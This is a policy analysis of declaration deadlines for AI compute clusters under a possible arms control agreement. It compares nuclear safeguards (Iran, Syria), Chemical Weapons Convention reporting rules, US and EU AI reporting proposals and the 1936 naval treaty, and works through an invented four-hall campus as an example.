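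Even the date of the decision was open to question. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said it had first intended the area for emergency shelters. If Iran had decided in 2006 to build an enrichment plant there, it would have broken the modified code even by its own account, because it did not suspend the code until March 2007.

The same problem could arise with AI clusters in converted buildings. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former factory, so inspectors would have learned nothing about the cluster from the date of the decision to construct the building. A rule for clusters would have to cover decisions to convert a building as well as decisions to construct one.

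**Darkhovin.** Iran resumed applying the modified code in January 2016, under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped in February 2021. The next test of the code was a planned 360-megawatt power reactor near Darkhovin in the southwest. The IAEA saw in satellite images from December 2023 that Iran had broken ground there, according to *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran.

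Iran had announced the reactor project on state television a year earlier, but a public announcement does not replace design information. By February 2024, neither Iran nor the IAEA had changed its position in 17 years. The IAEA reported that month that modified Code 3.1 was still a legal obligation, which Iran could not alter or suspend alone. Iran maintained that it had to give notice only six months before nuclear material arrived.

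Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled its plans to check the plant's design. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had received no updated design questionnaires from Iran since June 13.

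The IAEA (2026) has since reported a broader legal argument from Iran, which said in a letter of February 2, 2026, that the attacks and continuing threats made the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." This argument would excuse Iran from ordinary inspections as well as from early notice under Code 3.1. Four days after the letter, the IAEA asked again to examine the design of the Isfahan plant and verify it on site.

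Iran had not let inspectors into the plant by November 13, 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was targeted in the 2025 attacks. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

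Inspectors learn little from even an early declaration if they cannot check it. Under the 1992 rule, a state should provide a plant's location among the first details. At Isfahan, the inspectorate has had a declaration for 17 months but still does not know exactly where the plant is.

The Security Council's older resolutions on Iran came back into force in the fall of 2025, although Iran disputes their validity. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, noted in June that the IAEA still considered Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement.

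### Syria's undeclared reactor

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The US government later said the building was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, that was nearly finished but not yet loaded with fuel. Syria said it was a non-nuclear military building. In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's Board found the following month that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement, partly by failing to provide the design information that Code 3.1 required.

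Under the old deadline, Syria could have admitted that the building was a reactor and still claimed that the fuel would not arrive for more than 180 days. Under the 1992 rule, building the reactor without telling the IAEA was already a violation, so this defense would have failed. But the reactor came to light through intelligence services rather than through the rule, and the Board did not reach its verdict until almost four years after the bombing.

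### The trouble with waiting for the material

The old rule's main fault was that it counted the 180 days back from the introduction of nuclear material. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, this gave no fixed reporting date, because the state decided when to introduce the material. A state could legally complete a plant and leave it empty and undeclared for as long as it liked. Lengthening the notice period to 360 days would not have fixed this.

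An AI agreement that set its declaration deadline by counting back from the arrival of chips would have the same weakness. A state could build halls with power and cooling for 100,000 chips and declare nothing, on the grounds that it had not yet scheduled any deliveries. If it then brought in chips without the required notice, the inspectorate might have only about three months to react, judging by the pace at Abilene.

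Unlike the decision to build, the arrival of nuclear material is a physical event that inspectors can often date. A decision happens in a meeting or on paper, and a state can misreport when it was made, as Iran is suspected of doing with Fordow. Nuclear material also leaves a trail, because states report many transfers to the IAEA. Chips would leave a similar trail only if the agreement tracked them, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would. The IAEA has used both events since 1992, and each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

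The nuclear deadlines themselves would fit AI clusters badly. Campus A, the invented four-hall site, passes its threshold, measured by installed capacity, at month 18. A rule modeled on the old code would require a declaration 180 days earlier, at about month 12, nine months into construction. A rule modeled on the 1992 code would require preliminary information at month 0, when the company decides to build.

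But the 1992 code also requires a completed questionnaire 180 days before construction starts. Campus A's company starts building three months after it decides to, so it would have to submit the questionnaire three months before that decision or postpone construction until at least month 6. Even the old code's 180 days would have required notice about two months before site work began at Colossus 1, which was built in only 122 days.

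## What notice does the Chemical Weapons Convention require for new and changed plants?

The notice required by the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on the type of plant. A state must declare a new facility for making nerve agents at least 180 days before the facility starts operating, but it can report an ordinary chemical plant months after the plant has crossed the declaration threshold. The nuclear rules give every new plant much the same timetable, but the convention has to cover everything from small laboratories that make nerve agents for testing gas masks to factories that make solvents in bulk. States send all these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague.

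The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets criteria for sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas and a few of their immediate ingredients, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is now a raw material for plastics. Plants that make other organic (carbon-based) chemicals form a fourth group.

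The Convention sets lower declaration thresholds and requires earlier notice for plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. A tonne is 1,000 kg.

| Group | A plant is declarable if it | Years that count | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | makes these chemicals at all, except for laboratories making under 100 g a year | Any planned operation | 180 days before it starts or changes, and yearly plans 90 days before each year |
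| Schedule 2 | produces, processes or consumes more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Any of the last three, or the next | Yearly plans 60 days before each year, and additions 5 days before they start |
| Schedule 3 | produces more than 30 tonnes of one chemical | The last or the next | As for Schedule 2 |
| Other organic chemicals | produces more than 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | The last | None |

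For every group, states also report on each year within 90 days after it ends. A state that joins the convention has 30 days to declare the plants it already has.

### Nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals

A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and it may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters.

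At least 180 days before such a facility starts work, the state must give the OPCW the facility's exact location and a technical description, with an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. Inspectors visit the facility, and the state and the OPCW negotiate an agreement on how later inspections will work. According to the OPCW's *Guidelines for Verification of Cessation of Activities at Closed Schedule 1 Facilities* (2018), the Executive Council, a body of member states, must approve that agreement before operations can begin. If the negotiations take longer than 180 days, operations must start later.

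The 180 days count back from a date the state chooses, which was the main fault of the old nuclear deadline. But a state could not legally use this to build a large nerve-agent plant and leave it empty and undeclared. Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, defines a chemical weapons production facility as equipment "designed, constructed or used" since 1946 for the final stage of making Schedule 1 chemicals, together with the building around it. Equipment counts even if it has never made anything. Article V forbids states to build new facilities of this kind, and the exemptions cover only small or incidental production. A nerve-agent plant left unfinished, as Iraq's enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat was, would therefore break the convention.

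This protection depends on the ban. An AI agreement could treat an empty hall as a violation only if it prohibited clusters of the size the hall was designed for. If it allowed large clusters and only monitored them, it would need an early declaration date instead.

Changes to a Schedule 1 facility also require 180 days' notice if they affect the original declaration. Since that declaration lists the equipment, even adding a reaction vessel could require notice. States can tolerate this rule because these facilities are few and small, but it would be much more burdensome for a large AI site. Campus A, the invented site with four halls, connects its first two halls at month 16, so its state would have to announce the connection at about month 10, two months before the first hall opens.

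### Industrial plants

Whether a plant that makes Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals must give notice depends on the amount of the chemical in a calendar year. For Schedule 2, this includes any amount that the plant processes, for example by purifying it, or uses up in making something else. The Schedule 2 threshold is 1 kg for BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, 100 kg for the two other toxic chemicals on the list, and 1 tonne for ingredients such as thiodiglycol.

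A Schedule 3 plant has to be declared only for producing the chemicals, so a factory that buys 50 tonnes of phosgene and turns it into plastics does not have to be declared for that. The state also gives less detail. It reports the amount as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and does not have to give the plant's capacity.

States report plants in the last group only on the basis of past output. If such a plant passes 200 tonnes in early January 2030, the state has until March 31, 2031 to report it, almost 15 months later. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization could complete 15 training runs of 10^26 operations. Yearly reports based only on past activity would be far too slow for large AI clusters, although they might be adequate for small ones.

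The convention also sets a higher threshold for routine inspection than for declaration. For Schedule 2 plants, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so a plant that makes thiodiglycol must be declared above 1 tonne but is open to routine inspection only above 10 tonnes. For Schedule 3, the inspection threshold is 200 tonnes. The OPCW therefore learns about many plants before they are large enough to inspect. An AI agreement could require declarations for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and limit inspections to those above 100,000. Inspectors could then follow a growing campus without visiting every small one.

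### A plant that exceeds its threshold once

Suppose a plant normally makes 0.6 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, but a large order raises its output to 1.4 tonnes in 2030. The table shows when the plant must appear in the state's yearly reports on past activities.

| Report due in March | Years that count | Highest yearly output | Declarable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2027 to 2029 | 0.6 tonnes | No |
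| 2031 | 2028 to 2030 | 1.4 tonnes | Yes |
| 2032 | 2029 to 2031 | 1.4 tonnes | Yes |
| 2033 | 2030 to 2032 | 1.4 tonnes | Yes |
| 2034 | 2031 to 2033 | 0.6 tonnes | No |

One year above the threshold puts the plant in three yearly reports, covering 2030, 2031 and 2032. It drops out in 2034 unless its owner expects another large order. The plant never reaches the 10 tonnes at which routine inspections begin, so the OPCW would know about it but would not normally inspect it.

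The state may also have to declare the extra production in advance. If the plant's owner expects the order by the fall of 2029, the state includes the extra production in its plans for 2030, which are due by November 1, 2029. If the order arrives unexpectedly in May and the extra production is to start on June 10, the state must declare it by June 5.

A similar look-back would help with clusters whose size goes up and down. Colossus 1, for example, lost about a quarter of its usable capacity for about two months in 2025. If that had taken it below a threshold, a three-year look-back would have kept the site declarable throughout, instead of requiring a new declaration once its capacity recovered. A look-back would also prevent an operator from escaping inspection by switching off a few racks at the end of the year.

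The look-ahead has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what the owner expects. A company that wants to avoid notice can forecast 0.9 tonnes. The later report on actual output reveals the difference, but only after the plant has made the chemical.

### Changes during the year

The five-day rule covers anything that a state adds to its yearly plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains what counts as an addition. At a Schedule 2 plant, additions include any increase in the planned yearly amount, work with another Schedule 2 chemical, a new type of activity, and production outside the announced three-month window. At a Schedule 3 plant, an increase counts only if it moves output into a higher range. Neither type of plant needs a new declaration for a decrease in output alone.

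The broad ranges for Schedule 3 plants spare states a lot of paperwork. A plant can raise its output from 300 to 900 tonnes without leaving its range, though going from 900 to 1,100 would move it into the next one. Ranges could also reduce paperwork for AI clusters, where chips arrive almost continuously during construction.

The Convention lets states wait until the next regular declaration to report a plant's new owner. This delay makes sense for chemicals, since the danger comes mainly from what a plant makes. It would suit AI clusters less well, because inspectors who want to know which developers can train leading models would need to hear sooner about a deal like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1.

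A plant can also become declarable without changing, because states can amend the schedules. They first did so in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The convention has a fairly quick procedure for technical changes. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, it takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval. An AI agreement would probably need such a procedure more often, because better training methods could soon make its thresholds too high.

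### Planned, tested and actual capacity

Although output decides whether an industrial plant is declarable, the convention also defines production capacity. Article II(10) describes it as the yearly amount of a specific chemical that a facility could make with the process it uses. If the process is not yet running, the planned process counts. The figure comes from one of two sources:

- **Nameplate capacity** is the output that the plant has reached in one or more test runs, under conditions chosen to produce as much as possible.
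- **Design capacity** is the corresponding theoretical figure, which engineers calculate. It applies only if there is no nameplate figure.

The Convention's definition of production capacity is the closest existing arms control law comes to settling how to measure an AI cluster. Under this definition, a plant's capacity is calculated before the plant runs, and a test result replaces the calculation when one exists. Capacity doesn't depend on how hard the owner runs the plant afterwards, so a factory that could make 100 tonnes a year but makes 20 still has a capacity of 100 tonnes.

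For example, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a design capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents, its theoretical maximum, before it runs. If its best acceptance test then reached 75% of that speed, its capacity would become 75,000 H100-equivalents. It would stay at 75,000 even if everyday jobs reached only 40% of the theoretical maximum.

If the threshold in this example were 80,000, the cluster would be declarable during construction but fall below the threshold once it had passed its tests. Its owner would therefore have a reason to run a poor test. The chemical definition partly guards against this by requiring test conditions that maximize output, but it does not specify who runs the test. An AI agreement could let inspectors watch the test, or it could keep using the theoretical maximum after construction, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and the American reporting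 proposal would.

The definition also ties capacity to a specific chemical, because the same equipment may make more of one chemical than of another, just as a cluster's speed depends on the number format. The definition refers to the capacity of "the relevant facility", which is harder to apply to a campus that a company builds in phases. If only the first of Campus A's four halls is standing, the facility could mean that hall, with 25,000 H100-equivalents, or the whole planned campus, with 100,000.

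The convention makes only limited use of capacity. Facilities that can make less than one tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical do not count as chemical weapons production facilities. States must also report the capacity of declared Schedule 2 plants, and inspectors consider both that capacity and how easily the plant could switch to making toxic chemicals when they decide how often to return. But a plant that can make 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year does not become declarable under Schedule 2 if it makes half a tonne and plans to make no more.

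A likely reason is that many chemical plants can make many different products, so a threshold based on what they could make might cover much of the industry. This argument is weaker for AI, because there are far fewer large clusters than chemical plants, and the clusters contain specialized chips. Their unused capacity is also a greater concern, since an operator can switch a cluster from light work to a large training run without rebuilding it.

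### From the company to the inspectorate

The convention binds states, but companies own many of the plants, so governments need domestic laws to obtain the information. The UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes Britain's system. Producing, possessing or using certain very toxic chemicals requires a license. A national authority also contacts about 350 organizations each year and collects data on the wider range of chemical activities that the law covers.

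Companies have to plan well ahead to meet these deadlines. On September 23, 2025, Britain sent the OPCW its 2026 plans for Schedule 2 plants, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A British company with such a plant must therefore have reported its expected output at least 100 days before the year began. The five-day rule allows much less time, and in that time the company has to inform the government and the government has to inform the OPCW, unless national law makes the company report earlier.

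Australia's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act, in the version published by the Australian Government (2014), uses both permits and notifications, with separate provisions for renewing, varying and transferring a permit. A similar law for AI could require a company to apply to vary its permit before it added a hall, and the government could then tell the inspectorate. The law would also have to specify which company holds the permit at a shared site like Abilene.

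### Late and missing declarations

About a quarter of the states with something to declare miss the deadline for reporting on the past year. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 88 states that declared activities for 2023. Of these, 68 were on time and 20 were late, ten by more than a month. The figures for 2024 were almost the same, with 69 on time and 21 late. Kuwait sent its declaration for 2024 on March 30, 2026, 364 days late.

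These figures make states look slightly more punctual than they were, because the OPCW treats a state's whole submission as on time if any part of it was. Punctuality has improved slowly. In November 2007, the Executive Council asked all states to meet their deadlines, but between 34 and 47 of them were late with each of the next six yearly reports. The number fell to 8 for 2018 and then rose to 28 for 2019, probably because the 2019 reports were due in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was closing offices. The OPCW (2026) still had timely submission on the Council's agenda in March 2026.

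States are more punctual with their plans than with their reports. For 2026, 35 of the 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 activities to declare sent their plans on time, and the other two, Türkiye and Belgium, were three and four days late. Of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities, 21 were on time. Only states with scheduled chemicals have to send plans, and they may have larger industries and more experienced officials than the many states that report only ordinary chemical plants, so the difference does not necessarily mean that plans are easier to prepare.

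The five-day rule works less well. According to the OPCW, states often fail to declare additional activities in time, and the inspectorate frequently learns of them only from the next yearly report or during an inspection. These delays also make inspections harder to plan. If states struggle to report a change in chemical production five days ahead, an AI agreement should not rely on equally short notice for a new hall or network link.

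The OPCW notes that states sometimes discover and declare a Schedule 2 or 3 plant only after it has been operating for several years. They often submit only the latest yearly report, and inspectors may not find out about the undeclared years until their first visit. One state, Tonga, had not made its initial declaration by the end of 2024.

It can also be hard to tell a missing declaration from an unnecessary one. Several states stop reporting a plant when its output falls below the threshold, although a Schedule 2 plant may still be declarable because of the look-back. The OPCW then cannot know whether the plant's output has fallen or an official has forgotten to declare it. In 2024 it asked eight states why they had declared activities for 2022 but nothing for 2023. It recommends that states list the plants that have dropped below the threshold. An AI agreement could make such a list compulsory,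 so that no cluster leaves the register without an explanation.

Trade data are one check on whether declarations are complete. States declare their yearly imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals by country, and the OPCW compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. The figures often disagree, sometimes for innocent reasons, such as a shipment that leaves one country in December and reaches another in January, or an official who confuses units of weight. The OPCW asks both states to look into each mismatch. Inspectors could do the same with AI chips if exporting and importing states both reported them, and chips are easier to count than chemicals in mixtures. If a state had imported 200,000 chips but declared clusters containing only 120,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 80,000.

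## Should a cluster be declared when its capacity is planned?

Under a planned-capacity trigger, a state declares a cluster once someone has committed to building it, even if construction hasn't started. This is the AI counterpart of modified Code 3.1, under which states report a nuclear plant when they decide to build it. A planned-capacity trigger gives inspectors more warning than a trigger at commissioning or at measured peak. But plans change, and a company can have a plan for months before anyone outside learns of it.

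### What counts as a plan

The rule has to specify when a site counts as planned. For example, it could require a state to declare a site within 30 days of the first commitment to build it, if the site would exceed the threshold once all phases were finished. Several events could qualify as that commitment.

| Event | Who can observe it | How easily the company can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Board decision | Directors and their advisers | Very easily, at another meeting |
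| Financing | Lenders and investors, and the public if the company sells bonds or shares | Only with the lenders' consent, in many cases |
| Building permit | The local authority, and often the public | By amending the application, or by never building |
| Power contract | The utility and the grid operator | At a cost, if the contract is binding |
| Chip order | The seller, and the exporting government if it licenses the sale | By cancelling, or by sending the chips to another site |

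The board decision usually comes first, but a company can misreport its date, as Iran may have done with its decision to enrich uranium at Fordow. The other events leave dated documents that outsiders hold. But any one of these events may be missing. A rich company can build with its own money, Colossus 2 ran without power from the local utility, and a company may order chips in bulk before it knows which site will get them. A rule that relied on a single event would be easy to avoid, so the rule should apply at whichever event comes first.

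Only the chip order shows computing capacity directly. A power contract gives a range of possible capacities, because the electricity that runs 25,000 H100s could instead run newer chips with the computing capacity of about 43,000 H100s.

The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, already defines a "definitive step" as an overt, verifiable action that shows a significant financial or legal commitment. Examples include a binding land purchase or lease, a binding power agreement, the start of excavation, a final site plan application, and non-cancellable orders for generators or chillers. A board decision would probably not qualify, because it is neither overt nor binding on anyone else.

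### The case for early declaration

Three arguments for requiring declaration when a cluster's capacity is planned are each partly true: inspectors gain time to prepare, builders can still change the design, and a state's failure to declare a visible building site becomes a violation in itself.

The faster a company builds, the less warning inspectors would get from a declaration at the planning stage. At Abilene, about 16 months passed between land clearing and the first large cluster. xAI brought the first chips at Colossus 1 online in 122 days, and it expected to start operations in its Southaven warehouse about two months after news of the purchase.

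Inspectors gain less from being able to alter a design for an AI cluster than for a nuclear plant. They might ask for space for their own equipment, or for cable routes that clearly show which halls are connected. Such requests are easiest to meet before construction, but technicians can still move a cable later far more easily than they can move a concrete wall. A company that builds many similar halls may also have settled the design before it chose the site, in which case inspectors would do better to negotiate once over the standard design.

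The most important claim is that an owner should have declared a site but did not. To support it, inspectors must also show that the site was meant to exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's margin of error for site power is a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If that margin is the same in both directions, inspectors would need an estimate of at least 84,000 H100-equivalents to be 90% sure that a site exceeded 60,000, and more if they did not know the type of chip. Many such estimates also rely on counting cooling units, which builders install late.

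An agreement could deal with this by shifting the burden of proof to the state. If a state had an undeclared site with a power supply above a certain level, it would have to show inspectors the site's permits and contracts. These documents would reveal the intended size much better than a photograph.

### The American proposal's six-month look-ahead

The Commerce Department's reporting proposal of September 2024 covered planned clusters as well as existing ones. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to notify the department each quarter if it was acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an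 incomplete notice and 7 days to clarify an answer.

Because the reporting dates were fixed, the amount of advance notice varied. A company that planned to acquire a cluster on October 14 had to report it by April 15, about six months ahead. If the planned date was October 20, the first notice was due on July 15, only 97 days ahead. A company could also complete a quick deal without giving any advance notice. If it decided on April 20 to buy a finished cluster and took it over on July 10, its first report would be due on July 15.

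The proposal also doesn't define "developing" a cluster. If development starts with construction, the government learns about a site before building begins, but if it starts when chips are installed, the hall may be almost finished by the time the government learns about it.

After filing a report, a company with nothing further to declare had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. If a company reported a planned cluster and then cancelled it, this requirement would have let officials tell the cancellation from a forgotten report. The OPCW often cannot make that distinction for chemical plants.

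The proposal did not require officials to ask where a cluster was or how large it would be, though they could have. The executive order behind it called for reports on the location and total computing power of each cluster, but the topics that the department's questions had to cover were mainly the training, security and testing of AI models.

The burden on companies was modest. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total and estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, they would have spent an average of about 330 hours a year each. The penalties were also modest. A company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, or a prison sentence of up to a year for those responsible, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). The fine would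 be unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on a site, though the threat of prison might.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposal, on January 20, 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then, according to *United States*, a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The department had conducted one mandatory survey of developers, in January 2024, but no company ever filed a quarterly notice. The proposal is therefore useful as a draft but provides no evidence of how well companies would report their plans.

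Another American rule, published five days before the revocation, required notice of planned data centers abroad. It let approved companies export advanced chips without a separate license for each sale. In return, some of them had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, 60 days before they built or installed data centers in a country not covered by their earlier notices. Approved companies also had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had installed at each facility. On May 13, 2025, two days before some of these requirements were to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

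### The EU's rule for expected training runs

The European Union has a similar duty in force for AI models rather than clusters. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criteria for "high-impact capabilities", or after it becomes known that the model will meet them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

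The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for this. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so they should estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if they later expect to exceed the threshold.

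The same test would suit clusters. A company that has ordered 100,000 chips and the electricity to run them knows that it will exceed a threshold of 60,000, regardless of what is written in its board minutes. The two weeks are also counted from a past event, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by rescheduling a future event, as a state could under the old nuclear rule.

But it is hard to establish when a developer knew that a model would reach the threshold, and Article 52 does not make the developer wait before starting to train. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could plan a run of 10^25 operations, start it immediately and finish well within the two weeks allowed for notification. Constructing a building takes much longer, so a two-week deadline would be more useful for clusters than it is for models.

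The Commission can also designate a model itself, without a notification. An inspectorate with an equivalent power could register a site that the state has not declared. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, so there is little experience with them yet.

### The American bills of 2026

In April, nine Democrats introduced the House bill that defines a "definitive step." It would require a developer to announce an AI data center to the public and to local elected officials at least 180 days before the first such step. If several companies develop, own or operate a site, they would have to issue one joint announcement, and each would be liable for all of it. An AI agreement could borrow this provision for sites like Abilene, where a government might otherwise have to assemble a declaration from three companies.

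In other ways, the bill is a poor model for an arms control declaration. It is about the effects of data centers on their neighbors, so the announcement must give the location, the resources needed and the environmental impact, but not the number of chips. It has no size threshold. A company would also have to name a site 180 days before it signed a purchase contract, and the owner could then raise the price.

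The main bills on advanced AI apply long after capacity is planned, when the cluster has already trained a model. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to advanced models 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

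Other proposals treat data centers as a local or national burden. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) wants developers to be open about their energy and water needs. The *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, calls for a federal rule on connecting very large electricity users to the grid. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Under such a ban, a new building site would be a violation whether or not anyone had reported it, as an unfinished nerve-agent plant is under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

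### Notice of warships in 1936

Governments have previously agreed to announce construction programs. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which let each signatory see what the others were about to build. The treaty limited the size and guns of warships but not their number. When it was signed, six countries were designing or building new battleships, according to the naval history site Navy General Board.

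Countries gave this notice in stages. In the first four months of each year, a country announced how many ships of each type it planned and the size of their largest guns. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, the start of construction, it gave the ship's dimensions, weight, speed and weapons. It reported the keel-laying date as soon as possible afterwards, and the finished ship's details within a month of completion.

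The four months were also a waiting period. A country could not lay the keel until four months after the others had received both the annual program and the ship's details, so a late notice delayed the ship. If the country made an important change to the design before construction, the four months started again. The treaty also covered half-finished ships that a country bought and ships that its yards built for foreign navies. An AI agreement would need similar provisions for a company that buys a half-built data center or builds one for a foreign customer.

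The four-month waiting period would be much harder on AI companies than it was on navies. British battleships of the time took about four years to build, so the wait added little. Colossus 1 took 122 days, so the same wait could have doubled the length of the project.

The treaty did not stop the naval arms race. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so it had no obligation to give notice. In November 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000. The three signatories asked Japan in February 1938 whether it was exceeding the limit. Japan refused to say, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942, but it stopped operating when war began in 1939.

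Germany agreed in 1937 to exchange the same kind of information with Britain, but it declared the weight of its battleship *Bismarck* as 35,000 tons when the real figure was more than 41,000. Japan's silence left the naval notices incomplete, Germany's false figure made them incorrect, and no inspectorate existed to check them. These failures are an argument for including every major builder and verifying what states declare. They are less relevant to whether states should give notice early.

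Under Article 29, the treaty sets no precedent for future treaties, but in a protocol of the same day the signatories expressed the hope that the system of advance notice would continue after the treaty expired.

### Cancelled and inflated plans

Many planned data centers shrink, move or are never built. OpenAI moved its planned Abilene expansion elsewhere, and the UAE may spread most of its giant campus across the country. If an inspectorate registered every plan, its register would include many clusters that did not exist.

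Requests for electricity are an especially poor guide to what will be built, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever it gets power first. The utility AEP Ohio had received data center requests for more than 30 gigawatts. In 2025 Ohio's regulators made large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they do not use it, and the requests fell to about 13 gigawatts. If a request had triggered a declaration, more than half of the declared capacity would have belonged to projects whose developers were unwilling to pay for a reservation.

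Planned clusters may be delayed, reduced or cancelled. This is a good reason to require a declaration only once there is a binding commitment to build, but a weaker reason to wait until commissioning. A missing declaration may leave inspectors unaware of a large cluster, which is worse than giving them some unnecessary paperwork. The 1936 London Naval Treaty required each country to list, every year, the ships it had announced but not yet started. States could do the same for clusters and mark each project as active, delayed, reduced or cancelled.

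Some states might also declare clusters they have no intention of building. If an agreement capped each state's total capacity and took declared plans into account when setting the caps, a state could use these declarations to get a higher cap. Declaring a plan should therefore not entitle a state to future capacity.

### Secrecy and strategy

Companies have good reasons to keep their plans secret. A declaration could reveal to competitors when a company will be able to train a larger model, and to landowners that it is looking for a site.

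Confidential declarations would solve part of this problem. The 1936 treaty required the other signatories to keep a country's notices confidential until that country published them. The Commerce proposal relied on an American law that forbids officials to publish such information unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. States could also declare in stages, as the IAEA's rule allows for nuclear plants, giving only the location, owner and approximate capacity at first and adding the layout and chip types later. Companies may still doubt that an inspectorate with staff from rival countries can keep their plans confidential.

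A state that declares a cluster early also reveals some of its strategy to other governments. A government that learns of a rival's plan for a million chips may decide to build two million. But satellite images already show large sites within months of work starting, and companies announce many of them. An early declaration mainly adds the intended final size, which could reassure a rival that had expected a larger cluster or alarm one that had expected a smaller one.

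The objection is most serious for military clusters and for states that expect an attack. After Iran's missile and drone attacks, the UAE has reason to worry about giving anyone precise locations and layouts. The inspectorate could let such states show it the detailed drawings on their own premises, as nuclear rules allow for especially sensitive plants. The inspectorate would still need the location, and a state at war might refuse to give it.

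### Modest plans that grow

A company could avoid the trigger by planning a cluster just below the threshold and enlarging it later. The naval treaty addressed this problem by restarting the waiting period after an important design change. For AI, the simplest defense is to judge a plan by what the site could hold. If the power supply and cooling are large enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state should declare 100,000, even if the company says it will install only 50,000.

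Declaring planned capacity works less well when the company has not decided how much to build. It may buy land for eight halls, build two and wait to see whether customers come. Land alone is weak evidence of a plan to build, since companies often buy more than they need. A rule could count a later phase only after the company had committed to the electricity, building or chips for that phase.

### Campus A

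Campus A, the invented site with four halls of 25,000 H100s each, becomes declarable at month 0, when its company decides to build all four halls. Its planned capacity is 100,000 H100-equivalents, well above the invented agreement's threshold of 60,000. The table compares this rule with the other notice rules at the same threshold. The entry for the Commerce look-ahead is based on the assumption that the company acquires the cluster at month 22, when the operator joins all four halls.

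| Rule | First notice | Effect on construction, due to start at month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity, within 30 days of the decision | Month 0 to 1 | None |
| House bill, 180 days before the first definitive step | Month 0 | Starts at month 6 at the earliest |
| 1936 treaty, four months before construction | Month 0 | Starts at month 4 at the earliest |
| Commerce look-ahead of six months | Month 16 to 19 | None |

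Campus A might never be reportable under the Commerce proposal, because its 100,000 H100s can perform 9.9 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second, just below the proposal's threshold of 10^20.

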